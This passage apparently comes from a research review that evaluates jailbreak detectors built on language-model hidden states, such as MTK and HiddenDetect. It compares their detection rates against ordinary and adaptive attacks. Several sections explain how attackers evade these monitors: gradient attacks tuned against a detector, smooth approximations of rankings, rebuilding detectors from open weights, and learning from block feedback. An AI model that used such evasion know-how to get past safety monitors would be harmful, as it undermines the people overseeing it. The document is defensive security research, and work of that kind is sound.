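Here *v* is the average variance over all the dimensions, *I* is the identity matrix, and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1. With measured variances of 9 and 1, for example, *v* is 5, and *λ* = 0.5 gives variances of 7 and 3. So when there are few examples, the method can treat the new attack as a roughly round cluster instead of estimating its exact shape.

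The training and test examples both came from SafeMTData, so the detectors may have learned how that dataset's conversations are written. Testing them on multi-turn attacks from another source would show whether they had learned something more general. Testing them on harmless conversations that gradually become more specific would also be useful, because a student's follow-up questions about chemistry may have a similar pattern to an attack.

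### MTK: comparing neighbours at every layer

Zhang and colleagues developed the detector Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) with adaptive attacks in mind. At every layer, MTK checks which known examples are closest to a new request. It flags the request if the sequence of results differs from those of benign requests.

The detector stores the last-token states of 800 benign and 800 plainly harmful requests. For a new request, it sorts these 1,600 examples by distance at each layer and records the position of the nearest benign one. Suppose that there are only three benign examples (B) and three malicious ones (M), and that a jailbreak produces these orders at three layers:

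| Layer | Stored examples, nearest first | Position of the nearest benign example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | M, M, B, M, B, B | 3 |
| 18 | M, M, M, B, B, B | 4 |
| 26 | B, M, B, B, M, M | 1 |

The jailbreak's sequence, or trajectory, is (3, 4, 1). An ordinary question that stays close to benign examples would have the trajectory (1, 1, 1). A detector that used only layer 26 could not distinguish the two.

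MTK averages the positions of the ten nearest benign examples to reduce the influence of any one example. This average ranges from 5.5, if the ten closest examples are all benign, to 805.5, if all 800 malicious ones are closer. An isolation forest, a collection of trees that repeatedly split data at random values, then scores the whole trajectory. An unusual trajectory ends up alone after fewer splits than a typical one. Zhang and colleagues train the forest only on benign trajectories, so MTK needs no jailbreaks, although the positions depend on the stored malicious examples.

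One group of researchers expects jailbreaks to resemble harmful requests at some layers and benign ones at others. In their tests with AutoDAN, jailbreaks came closer to malicious examples around layers 16 to 20 and moved towards benign ones after about layer 22. This fits HiddenDetect's finding that signs of refusal fade in the last layers.

MTK did well on ordinary attacks. Its average AUROC across ten kinds of text attack was between 0.923 and 0.953 on four text-only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. HiddenDetect's averages on the same models ranged from 0.584 to 0.895.

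MTK's lead was smaller on vision-language models. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, MTK averaged 0.940 over attacks from MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailbreakV-28K, and HiddenDetect averaged 0.928. HiddenDetect did better on MM-SafetyBench, scoring 0.968 to MTK's 0.911. On Qwen-VL-Chat, MTK averaged 0.924 and HiddenDetect 0.878. MM-Vet was the only benign set in this comparison, so the scores may partly reflect the dataset shortcuts described in the previous section.

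### When the attacker knows the detector

For the adaptive tests, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker had full access to the model and the detector. They took an existing attack that uses the model's gradients to search for text that makes the model comply, and adapted the attack separately to each of five detectors. All these tests used text-only models, Llama2-7B and Vicuna-7B.

Besides HiddenDetect, GradSafe and MTK, the test included SaP, which learns a set of flat boundaries around the safe region of one layer, and HSF, which applies a small neural network to the final layer's states for the last few tokens. Zhang and colleagues set each threshold to flag 5% of a separate set of benign prompts, and the actual false positive rates in the adaptive tests were between 3% and 9%. The table gives the share of attacks that each detector caught:

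| Detector | Ordinary attack, Llama2 | Adapted attack, Llama2 | Adapted attack, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

An input that avoids detection is useful to an attacker only if it also gets a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the attack success rate by the share of attacks that the detector missed. For HiddenDetect on Llama2, 81% of the attacks succeeded and the detector missed 96%, which gives a combined rate of 78%. On Vicuna, its combined rate was 90%. MTK's combined rates were 17% on Llama2 and 13% on Vicuna.

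Multiplying the two rates is accurate only if the detector is equally likely to miss successful and failed attacks. If the attacks that worked were also the hardest to detect, the true rate for MTK could be as high as 24% on Llama2 and 15% on Vicuna. Even then, MTK would have done far better than the other four.

One explanation for HiddenDetect's collapse is that its score depends almost entirely on one direction out of thousands in each layer, so an attacker can lower the score and still have plenty of freedom to make the model comply. Zhang and colleagues give more weight to another explanation, that the harmful signal moves to layers the detector does not monitor. Both may be true, but an attacker would still have that freedom within each layer even if the detector monitored all of them.

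They may not have attacked the published version of HiddenDetect. They describe the detector as comparing hidden states directly with the refusal vector, whereas the published method first decodes the states into word scores. They may only have simplified the description.

### How strong is the evidence for MTK?

MTK is harder to attack because it records positions in a ranking. A small change to the input usually leaves every position the same, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. However, an attacker can replace the ranking with a smooth approximation and use its gradient. Zhang and colleagues tried three approximations with nine settings each on Llama2, and the highest combined rate of success and evasion was 19%.

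In one setting, MTK caught only 29% of these attacks, but only 21% produced a harmful answer. The attacker seems to face a trade-off, since a text that looks benign enough to pass may no longer make the model comply. The experiments do not show that this trade-off is unavoidable. An attack built on a better approximation might both evade the detector and get a harmful answer, and a detector's developers have little reason to keep looking for one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a future attack could stay close to benign examples at every layer and still obtain harmful answers.

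It is also unclear how many attacks the result is based on. The paper describes a comparison with 500 attacks per detector. But in the series of tests that supplied MTK's main result on Llama2, all nine detection rates match multiples of 1/21 after rounding, as they would if each test had used 21 attacks. In that case, the 76% would mean that MTK detected 16 of 21 attacks, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 92%.

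The results were also measured at a false positive rate of about 5%. At stricter thresholds, MTK misses more attacks, even ones not designed to evade it. It caught 74% of the ordinary gradient-based attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, and 19% at 0.1%.

MTK's performance against adaptive attacks on vision-language models is uncertain, because the tests on LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat used only existing attacks. The text results are relevant to LLaVA, which is built on Vicuna, but a detector that withstands adaptive text attacks might still fail against adaptive images. Images could make evasion easier because an attacker can change thousands of pixel values by tiny amounts, while changes to text have to replace whole tokens.

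### Which other detectors faced an adaptive test?

Most tests of the other detectors used attacks that were not designed to evade them. Liang and colleagues write that their evaluation of Learning to Detect cannot fully anticipate attacks that specifically manipulate internal representations, and leave such attacks to future work. The main experiments with MCD and KCD do not include an attacker who targets either detector. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could study published defences to get around them, but think the benefits of publication outweigh the risk. Jiang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on fixed collections of attacks.

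Two of the six attacks in Liang and colleagues' test, VAJM and UMK, use gradients, as adaptive attacks often do, but only to make the model answer. HiddenDetect's high AUROC on VAJM shows that optimising an image against the model does not automatically defeat the detector. This result is weak evidence of how HiddenDetect would perform on an image optimised against both the model and the detector.

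### Can the defender keep the detector secret?

A company that runs a closed model can reply that full access is an unrealistic assumption, because the company does not have to publish the weights, the detector or the scores. An attacker then sees at most whether the system blocked a request and, without the hidden states, cannot measure how close an input is to passing. Hua and colleagues also say they deliberately designed their detectors to need internal access, which providers have, but their reason is that it allows early and accurate detection, not that it keeps attackers out.

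Keeping a detector secret makes adaptive attacks harder, but an attacker who can send many requests can still learn from which ones the system blocks. In *Blind, Not Weak*, an attack that used feedback succeeded 5.4 times as often as the same attack without it. The system in that study screened the text of requests, and a detector based on hidden states might reveal more or less information.

The reply is much weaker for open-weight models, because anyone who runs one on their own computer can leave out the detector. If a company offers the model online with a detector, an attacker can download the same weights, rebuild the detector and prepare inputs in private. HiddenDetect is especially easy to rebuild because its word list is public and its refusal direction comes from the model's own vocabulary.

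The operator of a learned detector could keep the training examples secret, but an attacker might be able to train a close substitute on public data. MTK had an average AUROC of 0.88 on Llama2 across several combinations of public reference sets, and changing the source of harmful requests hardly affected Learning to Detect's average. This stability helps developers who lack perfect data, but it also suggests that a detector's behaviour may not depend much on which examples its operator keeps private. Researchers could measure how much protection secrecy provides by preparing attacks on a substitute and counting how many also get past the original detector.
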